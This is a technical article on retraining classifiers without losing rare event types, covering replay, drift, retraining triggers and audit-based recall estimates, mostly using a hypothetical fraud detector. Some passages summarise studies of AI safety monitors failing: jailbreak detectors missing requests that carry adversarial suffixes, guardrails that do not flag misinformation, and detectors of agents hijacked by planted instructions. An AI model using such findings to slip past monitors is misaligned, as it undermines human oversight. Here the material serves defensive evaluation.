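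Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that updates itself when an anomaly detector flags a prompt as unlike its training data. The detector flagged none of the examples of the two kinds of misinformation, because they read like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard therefore was not updated on them, and its F1 was 18.8 on the territorial claims and 70.1 on physical harm. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. The researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on all the examples of those four threats, including the unflagged ones, and it still scored below Sangfor's guardrail.

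### Choosing the mix

Every update should include correct detections and ordinary harmless cases as well as mistakes. In 30 days, the hypothetical team's analysts confirm 5,250 events and 24,750 false alarms, and randomly sampling 1,000 unflagged cases a day would add 30,000 more cases. If the team can train on more harmless cases, it should, but it should leave out those that resemble type B, as described earlier.

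A team with one-sided feedback shouldn't copy Sangfor's formula directly. The formula ties the number of easy examples to the number of hard ones with the same label, so a team that has no known misses and is confident about its detections would keep no events. The team should instead keep every confirmed event. False alarms need no extra weight because they are already plentiful.

If the team knows the event types, it should give extra weight to every event of a rare type, not only the misses. The 30 days of confirmed events include 120 of type B and 5,130 of type A. Counting each type B event six times would give type B about an eighth of the events' total weight, the share that blond men had among blond people in the CelebA test described above. That weighting is a sensible starting point but hasn't been proven optimal. If the team doesn't know the types, it can upweight the misses instead,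 but only after someone has checked their labels.

The team should compare several weights, including a weight of one, and choose the one with the best recall on held-out type B events. The Waterbirds result suggests that even a dozen or so held-out events can be a useful guide. These events should include misses found by searching or random checks, not only events that the detector already catches. If recall keeps rising on the training events while it falls on the held-out ones, the model is memorising, and the team should stop training earlier or reduce the weight. After training, the team should adjust the scores to account for the weights, or set a new threshold using data with the natural share of events.

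For type C, extra weight mostly makes the classifier memorise a dozen events a year. Sangfor's approach of generating variants from a description is more promising, but it starts from 30 examples, which would take two and a half years to collect at one a month. The team could get examples sooner from other organisations, or ask investigators to write realistic ones, and save the real events for testing.

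## Updating on a stream without forgetting rare cases

Once the training set is ready, a team can update a classifier in three ways. It can fine-tune the current version by continuing its training on only the newest cases. It can retrain on a recent window, such as the past seven days. Or it can train a new version from scratch on every case it has kept, as Sangfor's guardrail system does in each round. Fine-tuning takes the least computing power, and training from scratch takes the most.

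The choice determines how many rare events the new version learns from. This table counts the events that the hypothetical team's analysts confirm. For type C, it assumes that every event is eventually discovered.

| Training data | Type A events | Type B events | Chance of no type C event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of checked cases | 171 | 4 | 97% |
| Seven-day window | 1,197 | 28 | 79% |
| Everything from the past year | 62,415 | 1,460 | Under 0.001% |

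If type C events occur independently, about once every 30 days, the chance that a window of d days contains none is e^(−d/30), which is 79% for seven days. The window must be 90 days long to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A team that fine-tunes only on the day's known mistakes is even worse off, because all 825 of them are false alarms.

### How frequent cases overwrite a rare type

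Most of a neural network's numerical parameters affect its scores for many types of case. For each training case, the learning algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error on that case. It averages the gradients over a batch of cases and moves the parameters a small step. If a type of case is missing from the batch, the other cases alone determine how the parameters that type depends on change.

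Suppose the day's four confirmed type B events share a feature with 100 of its false alarms, and one parameter determines the score of every case with that feature. Under log loss, the usual measure of error in training, each case pushes the parameter in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. At a score of 17.5%, each false alarm pushes down by 0.175 and each type B event pushes up by 0.825. The false alarms push down by 17.5 in total, and the type B events push up by 3.3. The score therefore falls until the two totals are equal, at 4 in 104, or 3.8%. If the batch contains no type B events, the score falls towards zero.

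If the team adds 20 stored type B events to the batch, their share rises to 24 in 124, or 19%. Mixing stored cases into each update is called replay.

### How much replay helps

Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, compared replay with plain fine-tuning. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise rotated handwritten digits, two at a time. With replay, about half of each batch came from a store of roughly 1,000 earlier examples. Each cell shows accuracy just after the network learned the pair, then accuracy at the end of training:

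| Digits, in order of training | Fine-tuning | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 99.4% → 41.3% | 99.4% → 95.2% |
| 2 and 3 | 76.7% → 44.4% | 76.4% → 59.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 89.8% → 21.5% | 83.6% → 51.2% |
| 6 and 7 | 85.4% → 68.0% | 79.2% → 74.5% |
| 8 and 9 | 91.9% | 87.9% |

Replay preserved nearly all accuracy on the first pair, but accuracy on 4 and 5 still fell by 32 points. Replay also lowered accuracy on the newest pair by four points.

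The results were similar for predicting flight delays when the data arrived one group of airlines at a time. Accuracy on the first group fell from 71.6% to 35.3% with fine-tuning, which is worse than random guessing, and to 53.6% with replay. When the flights arrived in date order, neither method caused any forgetting on average, presumably because each period included mostly the same airlines.

A bank's payments also arrive in date order, so its classifier's overall accuracy may look just as stable. But type C disappears from the stream for about a month at a time, so for that type the stream is more like the one in which whole groups of airlines disappear.

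Du also gives a condition for replay to work. Suppose the gradient from the new cases worsens performance on an old type with strength a, while the gradient from the stored cases improves it with strength b. If stored cases supply a share λ of the update, the update does not harm the old type if λb is at least (1 − λ)a, so λ must be at least a/(a + b). If a is 1 and b is 3, stored cases must supply at least a quarter of the update.

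The condition works only if b is positive, meaning that the stored cases as a whole favour the old type, which may not be true when that type is rare. If the store contains almost no type B events, its gradient comes almost entirely from other cases, and replaying more stored cases could lower type B's scores further.

### What to keep in the store

A store of 10,000 randomly chosen past cases would contain an average of 1.8 type A events and 0.2 type B events, and would have an 82% chance of containing no type B events. It would need five million cases to contain an average of 100 type B events.

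If the hypothetical team kept its 10,000 checked cases in a single queue, the contents would turn over every ten days, and a type C event would usually be gone before the next one arrived. The store must therefore be divided by type. In *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models*, Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025) mention keeping a separate queue of equal length for each class, so that a new case displaces only an older case of its own class. The team's event types share one label, so it would need a queue for each type.

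The team could also keep every confirmed event, unless privacy rules require deletion. There are only about 64,000 a year out of 365 million cases, so storing them costs little. This would also preserve examples of event types that nobody has named yet and that therefore have no queue. The queues would still help the team decide which stored events go into each batch.

Many systems for streams of tabular data use decision trees, which forget differently from neural networks. Lourenço and colleagues describe trees that grow as data arrives. When a branch splits, the new branches start with empty counts. A class that doesn't appear again has no counts there, so it doesn't affect later splits and the tree has no basis for predicting it. Copying the old counts into the new branches helps, as does replay.

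### Equal replay, unequal forgetting

Storing the same number of cases of every type doesn't protect all types equally. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) trained image classifiers on groups of new classes while replaying the same proportion of images from every old class. Across 1,200 updates, they measured what share of its original accuracy each old class lost.

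The gap between the most and least forgotten classes averaged between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the images and the number of updates. A gap of 0.6 could mean that one class lost 70% of its original accuracy while another lost 10%. Forgetting also differed beyond the extremes, with the more forgotten half of the classes losing about a quarter more of their accuracy than the other half. The original classes were all equally common, so rarity didn't cause these differences.

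Much of the difference seems to come from how well the stored images represent their class. A small sample produces a somewhat different gradient from the full set. Tamajo and colleagues measured how much this gradient mismatch worked against each class during an update. On one image collection, this measure predicted which classes would be forgotten most, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. On a harder collection, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.68. These correlations don't prove that the mismatch causes the forgetting.

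A team could hardly use this measure as a forecast, because it requires the full original data. A simpler measure, how similar each old class looked to the new ones before training, had a correlation of only 0.25 by the third group of classes in the harder collection. The practical course is to start with equal shares, test each type after every update, and replay more of any type whose recall falls.

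### Changing the training algorithm

Training from scratch on all the data avoids the problem of types dropping out of the stream, but common cases can still overwhelm rare ones within a single training run. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FOGO* with ten image classes, five of which kept only a tenth of their training examples. The gradients from the common and rare classes pointed in conflicting directions throughout training.

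Most training algorithms also update the model using a running average of recent gradients, which puts rare types at a further disadvantage. At natural rates, a batch of 1,000 cases contains a type B event about once in 50 batches. With a common setting, each step keeps 90% of the running average, so one type B event's contribution shrinks to 0.5% of its original size by the time the next event arrives.

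FOGO is a training algorithm that evens out the strength of the directions in this average so that a few common ones don't dominate. It also keeps a compact record of earlier directions and removes the part of each new step that conflicts with them. On the unbalanced images, it reduced forgetting of the rare classes by about six points compared with two established algorithms. Accuracy rose by two to three points for both rare and common classes.

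The method doesn't need to store any old cases, which could suit a hospital that must delete patient records. In a test where the same objects appeared first in one visual style and then in others, such as photographs and sketches, it did slightly better without replay than a standard algorithm did with it:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average forgetting, in points | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
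| Standard algorithm | 83.3% | 15.5 | Under 0.1 MB |
| Standard algorithm with replay | 87.5% | 9.8 | 57.4 MB |
| FOGO | 87.9% | 6.8 | 0.55 MB |
| FOGO with replay | 90.2% | 4.2 | 58.0 MB |

The gains may not carry over to events as rare as type B. Each rare class in the unbalanced test made up about 2% of the training images, roughly 900 times type B's share of the traffic. FOGO also can't preserve an ability the model never had, so it wouldn't recover the 80% of type B events that the detector misses.

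*Age of Learning* (Wang, Forsström and colleagues, 2026) uses the persistence of errors to decide what the model should concentrate on. In the version for streams, each class has a counter that rises by one whenever the model's accuracy on that class is below a threshold and resets to one when accuracy reaches the threshold. The extra weight for each class depends on a moving average of its counter, which helps keep the class from losing that weight after a single successful update.

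The researchers tested this on streams where the most common class was 200 times as frequent as the rarest and the classes' frequency ranking changed every ten steps. Average accuracy over three runs rose from 76.7% to 79.8% with ten classes and from 42.8% to 45.1% with 100. At the same imbalance, the method gave no gain when the ranking changed at every step. These figures cover all classes together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the rarest classes.

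For the hypothetical detector, the counters would have to track event types. Type B's counter would rise steadily at 20% recall. Type C's would rarely change, because a class that doesn't appear keeps its old count. As with boosting, mislabelled cases may also gain more and more weight, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### When old cases are still worth keeping

The old cases discussed so far were all worth remembering, but some kinds of drift make old cases misleading. Cossu and colleagues distinguish virtual drift, where the mix of cases changes but every old case would still get the same label, from real drift, where some old cases would now get a different label.

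Under virtual drift, a team should keep its old rare events, however old they are. If type B fraud stops for three months and then returns, the stored events are as useful as before. If type B grows from 20 events a day to 500, the detector's boundary around type B is still rough, and the stored events help refine it before many new ones arrive. Old harmless cases are easier to discard because recent traffic supplies plenty of similar ones.

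Replay can do harm under real drift. Suppose a burst of tiny payments used to mean a thief was testing a stolen card, and the team has 200 stored frauds with this pattern. A transit company then starts charging passengers in the same way, which adds 50 genuine payments a day. If the team trains on all of these cases equally, the pattern's score stays above the flagged-case average of 17.5% for 18 days. If the stored frauds instead make up a fixed share of every batch, the score may never fall below that average. Cossu and colleagues warn that training on contradictory cases can stop a model from settling on an answer.

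Old harmless cases can also hide a new kind of event. For example, the team might have 10,000 stored genuine payments with a certain pattern when fraudsters begin to use it 20 times a day. After 30 days, frauds will make up only 5.7% of the examples with that pattern, even if analysts confirm every fraud.

In both examples, the team should remove the contradicted cases from training and keep everything else. Real drift often affects only a small part of the data, so deleting everything before a certain date would also throw away valid type B and type C events. Archiving the contradicted cases is better than destroying them, because old patterns sometimes return. To find out which kind of drift it has, the team can ask an expert to relabel a few stored cases of each type by current standards.

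### Correcting rare classes without retraining

A team can avoid forgetting by leaving the main model unchanged. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for sorting objects in driving-camera video into six classes. Its main model, trained in advance on about 1.7 billion images, was more accurate than four systems that kept retraining a smaller network, by up to 16%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the smaller network was also an older and weaker design.

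The fixed model was right 88.8% of the time overall but only 53.8% of the time on trucks. It labelled 41.0% of trucks as cars but only 0.5% of cars as trucks. DIALER corrects such confusions with adapters, small add-on models trained in advance on labelled public images. When the main model gives a common label such as "car" with low confidence, the system looks up the adapters for similar-looking images. Each adapter slightly changes the features the main model has already computed, and the original classifier then rescores them. If there is time before the next images arrive, larger models can re-examine the hardest cases.

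The adapters raised accuracy on trucks to 71.5%, and the larger models added only one point. Accuracy fell by 0.8% on cars and 0.4% on people. Across the rare classes, accuracy rose by up to 14.0%, compared with 6.0% for a single shared correction network, so separate adapters for specific confusions seem worthwhile.

Ryu and colleagues note that rare objects appear too seldom in live video to teach a model much, so they used public collections. A bank would have a harder time finding a public collection of type B frauds. The system also reviews only low-confidence answers, so it would not review an event that the model missed with high confidence. A 0.8% loss in accuracy on harmless cases would give the hypothetical detector about 8,000 more false alarms a day.

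An older design, described by Nguyen, Wang and Akoglu (2019) in *Continual Rare-Class Recognition with Emerging Novel Subclasses*, also gives each known rare type its own detector and adds one general detector of rare events. Training penalises the general detector for relying on the same features as the specialised ones. When the method was used to find words that could separate corporate risks from other documents, the general words included "fraud" and "breach", while "malware" was specific to cyberattacks. If the general detector flags a document but every specialised detector rejects it, the system reports a possible new type. The system grows only when somebody adds a rare type, but it discards anything the general detector misses.

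Lourenço and colleagues propose a fixed model that takes labelled examples as part of its input for each prediction. Some models for tabular data can take more than 500,000 examples this way. The model's parameters don't change, but the model can still stop recognizing a rare type if the team leaves that type out of the examples. A random selection of 500,000 cases from the hypothetical traffic would include about ten type B events.

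### When another team changes the input features

Updating a different model can also make a classifier fail. Many safety filters are small classifiers that use a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If engineers replace the language model, the new one produces different numbers for the same text, but the filter was trained on the old ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by adding random noise to a toxic-comment filter's embeddings. The filter's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell much less, from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. A team that monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

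The noise was large, although the paper presents it as a very small change. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 to each of the roughly 900 numbers in an embedding, which gave the noise a total length of about 0.6, compared with the embedding's length of one. A real update would also change the numbers more systematically than random noise does. The experiment shows how badly a filter can fail while losing little confidence, but not how often real updates cause such failures.

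Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the filter whenever the language model changes. The team can do this for rare types only if it has kept the original texts. If it has stored only the embeddings of its old type B events, the new model can't process them, and the team would have to collect the events again. DIALER's adapters have the same weakness because they rely on one model's features.

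### When to update

Teams usually retrain on a fixed schedule, after a drift alarm detects a change in the incoming data, or after a performance alarm detects worse predictions. A schedule is simple but wastes computing power when little has changed. A performance alarm responds to actual mistakes but can't detect them until labels arrive.

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, compared retraining at every step with a drift alarm that needs no labels. The alarm measured how far recent inputs differed from those at the last retraining, and went off when this measure rose two standard deviations above its running average. In the table, a lower log loss is better:

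| Data | Log loss, retraining at every step | Log loss, drift alarm | Retraining runs with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% as many |
| Share prices | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% as many |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% as many |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% as many |

The alarm avoided a great deal of retraining with almost no loss in performance on the artificial data and the page views. The share-price result is weak evidence, because a model that always answered "50%" would have a log loss of 0.693, better than either method. The alarm failed badly on the heartbeats. Shikhman attributes this to large differences between patients, which hid the changes that mattered for telling normal beats from abnormal ones.

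Neither kind of alarm is likely to react to the loss of a rare type. If the hypothetical detector stopped catching type B, it would miss four more events a day, and its total errors would rise from 850 to about 854. The daily total already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 29. Even with perfect labels, the team would have to average about 210 days of errors for a rise of four to reach two standard deviations. An alarm that compares each day with a running average would probably never go off, because the average would rise to include the extra errors before they could be detected. If the same update also improved type A, as in the example at the beginning, total errors would fall to 846 and the alarm would record an improvement.

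A drift alarm is even less suitable, because type B makes up only 0.002% of the inputs, which would look almost the same if type B tripled or disappeared. When an update causes the loss, the inputs don't change at all. Some systems keep older models in case old conditions return, but Lourenço and colleagues note that a system may not check whether these models are useful unless a drift alarm goes off. An older version that could still detect type B might therefore go unused.

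Counting confirmed events separately for each type works much better. Analysts normally confirm four type B events a day, and the chance of two days in a row with none is about 0.03%. Such a gap means either the fraudsters have stopped or the detector no longer catches them. The team can find out which by running its stored type B events through the current detector.

For type C, even a month without a confirmed event is normal, so a count can't serve as an alarm. After any confirmed miss, the team should search for similar cases and update the detector. It should also retrain from scratch on a fixed schedule, using all data that is still valid, so that the few type C events it has return to training even if no alarm goes off.

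## Measuring coverage of rare events before and after retraining

Testing a retrained classifier on some of the original's mistakes, held back from retraining, gives an inaccurate measure of both versions.

On a test made up only of the old version's misses, the old version always scores zero, so the new version can only match or beat it. In the earlier example, a retrained version catches six more type A events a day but loses all four of the type B events that the detector used to catch. If it still catches every type A event that the old version caught, its recall on the 25 old misses is 24%, which looks like a clear improvement. The test doesn't include the four lost type B events, because the old version caught them.

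Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, measured how large this distortion can be. They took a model that answers questions about pictures and trained it on its own failures. Each test item was a pair of yes/no questions about one picture, and the model had to get both right. They tested it on failures held back from training and on pairs drawn whether or not the old model had failed on them:

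| Test pairs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| Pairs drawn regardless of failure | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Negated questions, held-out failures | 15.3% | 88.9% |
| Negated questions, drawn regardless of failure | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Negated questions about absent objects, drawn regardless of failure | 88.0% | 65.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary negated questions ("Is there no toaster...?") fell by nine points, although negated questions had appeared to be one of the successes on the failure test. The whole loss was on questions about absent objects, which made up only 6% of the negated questions in training.

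The old model scored 10% on questions it had previously failed because the test instructions differed slightly from those used to collect the failures. When the researchers also reworded the questions, it scored 25%. Some failures are borderline, so almost any change to the model will appear to fix a few of them. The same change will also break some borderline successes, but a test made only of failures doesn't include those.

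The failure test also made bad training data look good. A model trained on failures with unverified labels correctly classified 76.0% of the held-out failures, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 80.8%, lower than before retraining.

Held-out mistakes may also resemble the mistakes used in training too closely. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) grouped a model's mistakes into clusters, retrained the model on most of one cluster and tested it on the remaining mistakes. On four datasets, accuracy improved by 46 to 68 points more on that cluster than on the others. So if most of a bank's collected mistakes come from one fraud scheme, a high repair rate is weak evidence of improvement on any other scheme.

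Some benchmark designers choose hard questions by keeping those that other models have failed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that five openly available models had all got wrong, and then evaluated different models. This avoids selecting questions against the model under test, but it doesn't make the questions representative. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets in a similar way with 18 models. The ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of filtering model, and the filtered sets contained disproportionately many questions on which human labellers disagreed.

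### Three test sets

Let R be the old version's recall on some type, b the share of its catches that the new version loses, and g the share of its misses that the new version gains. The new recall is then

R(1 − b) + (1 − R)g.

A test made only of missed events measures g, the share of misses that retraining fixes, but not the loss of events the classifier used to catch. For type A, where recall R is 95%, losing 5% of the old catches lowers recall by 4.75 points, which nearly cancels the 5 points gained by fixing every miss. For type B, where R is 20%, the same 5% loss lowers recall by only one point. The formula also fits Qi and Wang's ordinary pairs, with accuracy in place of recall. Retraining fixed 73.8% of the failures and broke 4.9% of the successes, which raised accuracy from 87.4% to 92.4%.

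To measure b, the team needs a set of cases that the old version caught. The old version scores 100% on this set, so the set can show only losses. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for retraining small language models in production, pairs each set of failures with a set of cases the model got right. The second set covers the different labels and is 30% to 100% as large as the first. This design is sound, but it can leave very few cases of each type. If the new version gets all ten cases of a type right, it could still miss a quarter of all the cases of that type that the old version would catch.

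The team also needs a frozen set of events for each type, including both catches and misses, that it never uses for training. Since the cases stay the same, any change in the score comes from the classifier. The team should record how it found each event. If all the frozen type B events came from alerts, the old version would appear to have 100% recall on type B instead of 20%. Adding misses from searches and victims' reports helps, but the mix of catches and misses still won't match the mix in the traffic. A frozen set is therefore better for comparing versions than for estimating recall.

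To estimate recall on current traffic, the team needs a fresh random sample that includes unflagged cases.

### Estimating recall from an audit

Uniform random checks find about one miss per 40,000 cases, so it makes sense to check more heavily where misses are likely and correct for the uneven sampling with importance weighting. If the team checks one case in ten from some group, each miss it finds there counts as ten.

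Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 15 of the 25 daily misses. The team audits 1,000 of these cases and 1,000 of the others:

| Unflagged cases | Number | Misses a day | Audited a day | Misses found a day | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 10,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 10 |
| All others | 989,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 989 |

On average, the weighted counts add up to 15 missed events from the first group and 10 from the second. Analysts check every flagged case, so the team knows that the detector caught 175 events. Estimated recall is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%.

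This works even if the scores are poor, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends such stratified audits, which sample separately from different score ranges, for platforms that must report on their moderation under EU law. It points out that a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person decides each label.

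The same weights allow a fair comparison of two versions. In 30 days, the team confirms 5,250 events from the old version's alerts and finds about 45 misses in the high-scoring group. Suppose it finds none in the other group, and the new version flags 5,000 of the 5,250 events and 30 of the 45 misses. Without weights, recall seems to fall from 99% to 95%. When each of the 45 misses is counted ten times, recall rises from 92.1% to 93.0%.

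### Why the estimate jumps around

A missed event with weight w adds w to the estimate with probability 1/w and zero otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of w − 1. The 15 high-scoring misses add 15 × 9 = 135 to the variance of a single day's estimate, and the ten low-scoring misses add 10 × 988 = 9,880, nearly all of the total. The standard deviation is therefore about 100 misses a day, when the true number is 25.

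Even when averaged over a month, the recall estimate will rarely be close to the true 87.5%, although it is right on average. The team has a 74% chance of finding nothing in the low-scoring group in 30 days, in which case it will estimate recall at about 92%. A single miss found there adds 33 to the estimated daily total and lowers the recall estimate to about 78%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches of legal documents. In one example, the true recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%. If the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, estimated recall is 100%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own work therefore have an incentive to check fewer documents.

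The remedy is to report a range for recall. Webber's preferred method uses the samples to estimate plausible counts of caught and missed documents, draws many pairs of those counts, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting recall figures. By a rougher rule, if n random checks find no misses, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 30,000 such checks in the low-scoring group, up to 99 misses a day could remain there, so the team should report that recall is about 92% but could be as low as 61%.

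Better sampling can narrow the range. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation for Australia's central bank in which sampling equally from ten strata and reweighting the results cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) grouped the cases and sampled suspicious ones more heavily within each group. On handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way measured the error rate about as precisely as 900 random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring suspicious cases without grouping them did no better than random sampling. The lowest error rate in their experiments was 0.44%, still more than 170 times the rate of misses among the hypothetical detector's unflagged cases.

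In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a daily audit of this kind that Pinterest has run for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every item some chance of selection. For three policies, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

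However, the audit can favour high scores too strongly. In a simulation, using the unmodified score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score, and squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified score, because the few violations with low scores then had such large weights that one of them could dominate the estimate.

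Large weights also magnify labelling errors. If reviewers mistake 0.1% of harmless cases for events, the hypothetical audit will produce about one false miss a day in the low-scoring group. Each counts as 989 misses, so estimated recall would fall to around 15%. Dobi and colleagues correct for such errors with the formula (m − f)/(r − f), where m is the measured rate of violations, f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is its recall. But only 0.001% of the low-scoring cases are missed events, a hundredth of f in this example, so even a slight error in estimating f would make the result unreliable. It's safer to have an expert check every apparent miss, which would take only three or four extra reviews a day.

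### How many events are enough

If a detector's recall on some type is 95% or lower, the chance that it catches 59 randomly chosen events in a row is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A test on 59 events with no misses therefore supports the claim that recall is above 95%, at 95% confidence. If there is one miss, the test needs 93 events. Other targets require different numbers:

| Claim | Events needed, with no misses | Time for 20 type B events a day | Time for 12 type C events a year |
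|---|---|---|---|
| Recall above 50% | 5 | Under a day | 5 months |
| Recall above 80% | 14 | Under a day | 14 months |
| Recall above 90% | 29 | 1.5 days | 2.4 years |
| Recall above 95% | 59 | 3 days | 4.9 years |
| Recall above 99% | 299 | 15 days | 25 years |

These times assume that the team learns of every event, including the ones the detector misses. Type B events found through alerts can't be used to estimate the current version's recall, because it caught all of them, but they can be used in the test for losses. If a new version flags all of 59 type B events that the current version caught, the team can be 95% confident that the new version misses less than 5% of the type B events the current one catches. At four confirmed events a day, collecting 59 takes 15 days.

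The events also have to be independent. If one fraudster makes 59 nearly identical payments in an afternoon, the detector will probably catch all of them or none, so together they provide little more evidence than a single payment would.

For type C, a full year of events with no misses supports only the claim that recall is above 78%. The team also can't train on the events it saves for testing without making the test meaningless. Cross-validation is a compromise in which the team trains several copies of the classifier, leaves a few type C events out of each, and tests each copy on the events left out of its training. This uses every event for both training and testing, but it evaluates the training method rather than the exact version the team will deploy.

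### Staged events as a substitute

A team that can't wait five years for 59 type C events can stage some, for example by having investigators make test payments that imitate the scheme, or by generating variants from a description. Staged events are a good way to check that the detector recognises a known pattern and still does after an update. They also test the whole system, including whether an alert reaches an analyst.

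But the team can't treat the share of staged events that the detector catches as its recall on real ones, because a small difference between the two can change the result completely. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. One detector caught only 0.7% of 850 harmful requests that were each followed by a string of text designed to make the model comply. When the researchers removed the added text, it caught 97%. A staged test without that text would have greatly overstated the detector's recall on requests that included it.

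Generated events can also contain accidental clues to their labels. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors of AI agents that have followed instructions planted by an attacker. A simple text classifier trained on synthetic records had an AUC of 0.999 on other records from the same collection, but only 0.52, about the same as guessing, on recorded runs from a different benchmark. In the synthetic training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless records but only 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits made almost no difference, because many other words also indicated the label.

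Variants generated from one description also share its errors, so 59 of them are weaker evidence than 59 independent events. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that benchmark results probably overestimate real safety, because real attackers can be more inventive than the people who write the tests. The team should therefore report results on real type C events separately from those on staged ones.

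### Choosing cases to learn from or to measure with

The best cases for improving a classifier usually aren't the best for measuring its performance. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated a person labelling 200 Amazon reviews, ten at a time, to train a classifier that recognises book reviews. After each batch, the system estimated the classifier's performance from the labels collected so far.

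With random reviews, the estimate was noisy but unbiased, and the classifier's F1 score reached 0.83. With uncertainty sampling, F1 reached 0.91, but the estimate was too low and fell as the person labelled more reviews, as one would expect when the labelled reviews are the hardest ones to classify. Starting with a text search for book reviews made the estimate too high at first.

The hypothetical team faces the same choice when it divides 2,000 daily audit checks between high-scoring and low-scoring unflagged cases:

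| High-scoring checks a day | Low-scoring checks a day | Misses found in a year | Standard error of estimated daily misses after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1,095 | No estimate possible |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 551 | 5.2 |
| 220 | 1,780 | 127 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 1,980 (uniform sampling) | 18 | 5.8 |

Putting every check in the high-scoring group finds the most misses to train on, but the team then learns nothing about the other 989,000 cases. The split in the third row gives the most precise estimate for 2,000 checks. The even split seems the best choice here because it finds more than four times as many misses as the third row, with a standard error only about a quarter larger.

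The team can also use the same labels for measurement and training, as long as it measures the current version and any candidate replacement on a day's audit before adding those cases to the training set. The next day's audit is a new sample, so it remains a fair test. Misses found through searches or tips should go into training or the frozen sets, but not into the recall estimate, because their chance of selection is unknown.

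### Realistic base rates and a fixed number of alarms

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of rare events than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues found that in eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations covered how the detectors would perform at a lower share.

The correction is simple if the team knows the detector's recall and its false-alarm rate. With events making up a share π of the traffic,

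precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.879, with recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack detected. In the hypothetical traffic, where 0.02% of cases are events, its precision would be under 0.1%, and it would raise about 192,000 false alarms a day.

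The choice of harmless test cases matters about as much. At the same 2% attack rate, this detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were designed to look suspicious. A test set that includes many past false alarms will therefore make precision look lower than it is in use.

Recent studies increasingly set a limit on false alarms and report recall within it. Pramod and colleagues report recall with false alarms on fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. They avoid F1 because it depends on the share of harmful cases in the test. The hypothetical detector would reach the 10% limit at about 100,000 false alarms a day, so a percentage means little without the volume of traffic. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) converts the rate to a daily count for an industrial plant, where a detector decides every 30 seconds.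 A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day at the plant, but would mean 1,000 for the hypothetical detector.

A threshold that meets the limit in testing may not meet it in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On real users' prompts, one detector flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model it monitored. Because nearly all its traffic is harmless, the hypothetical team can avoid this problem without labels. It can run each version on the same day of real traffic and set each threshold so that the version flags exactly 1,000 cases.

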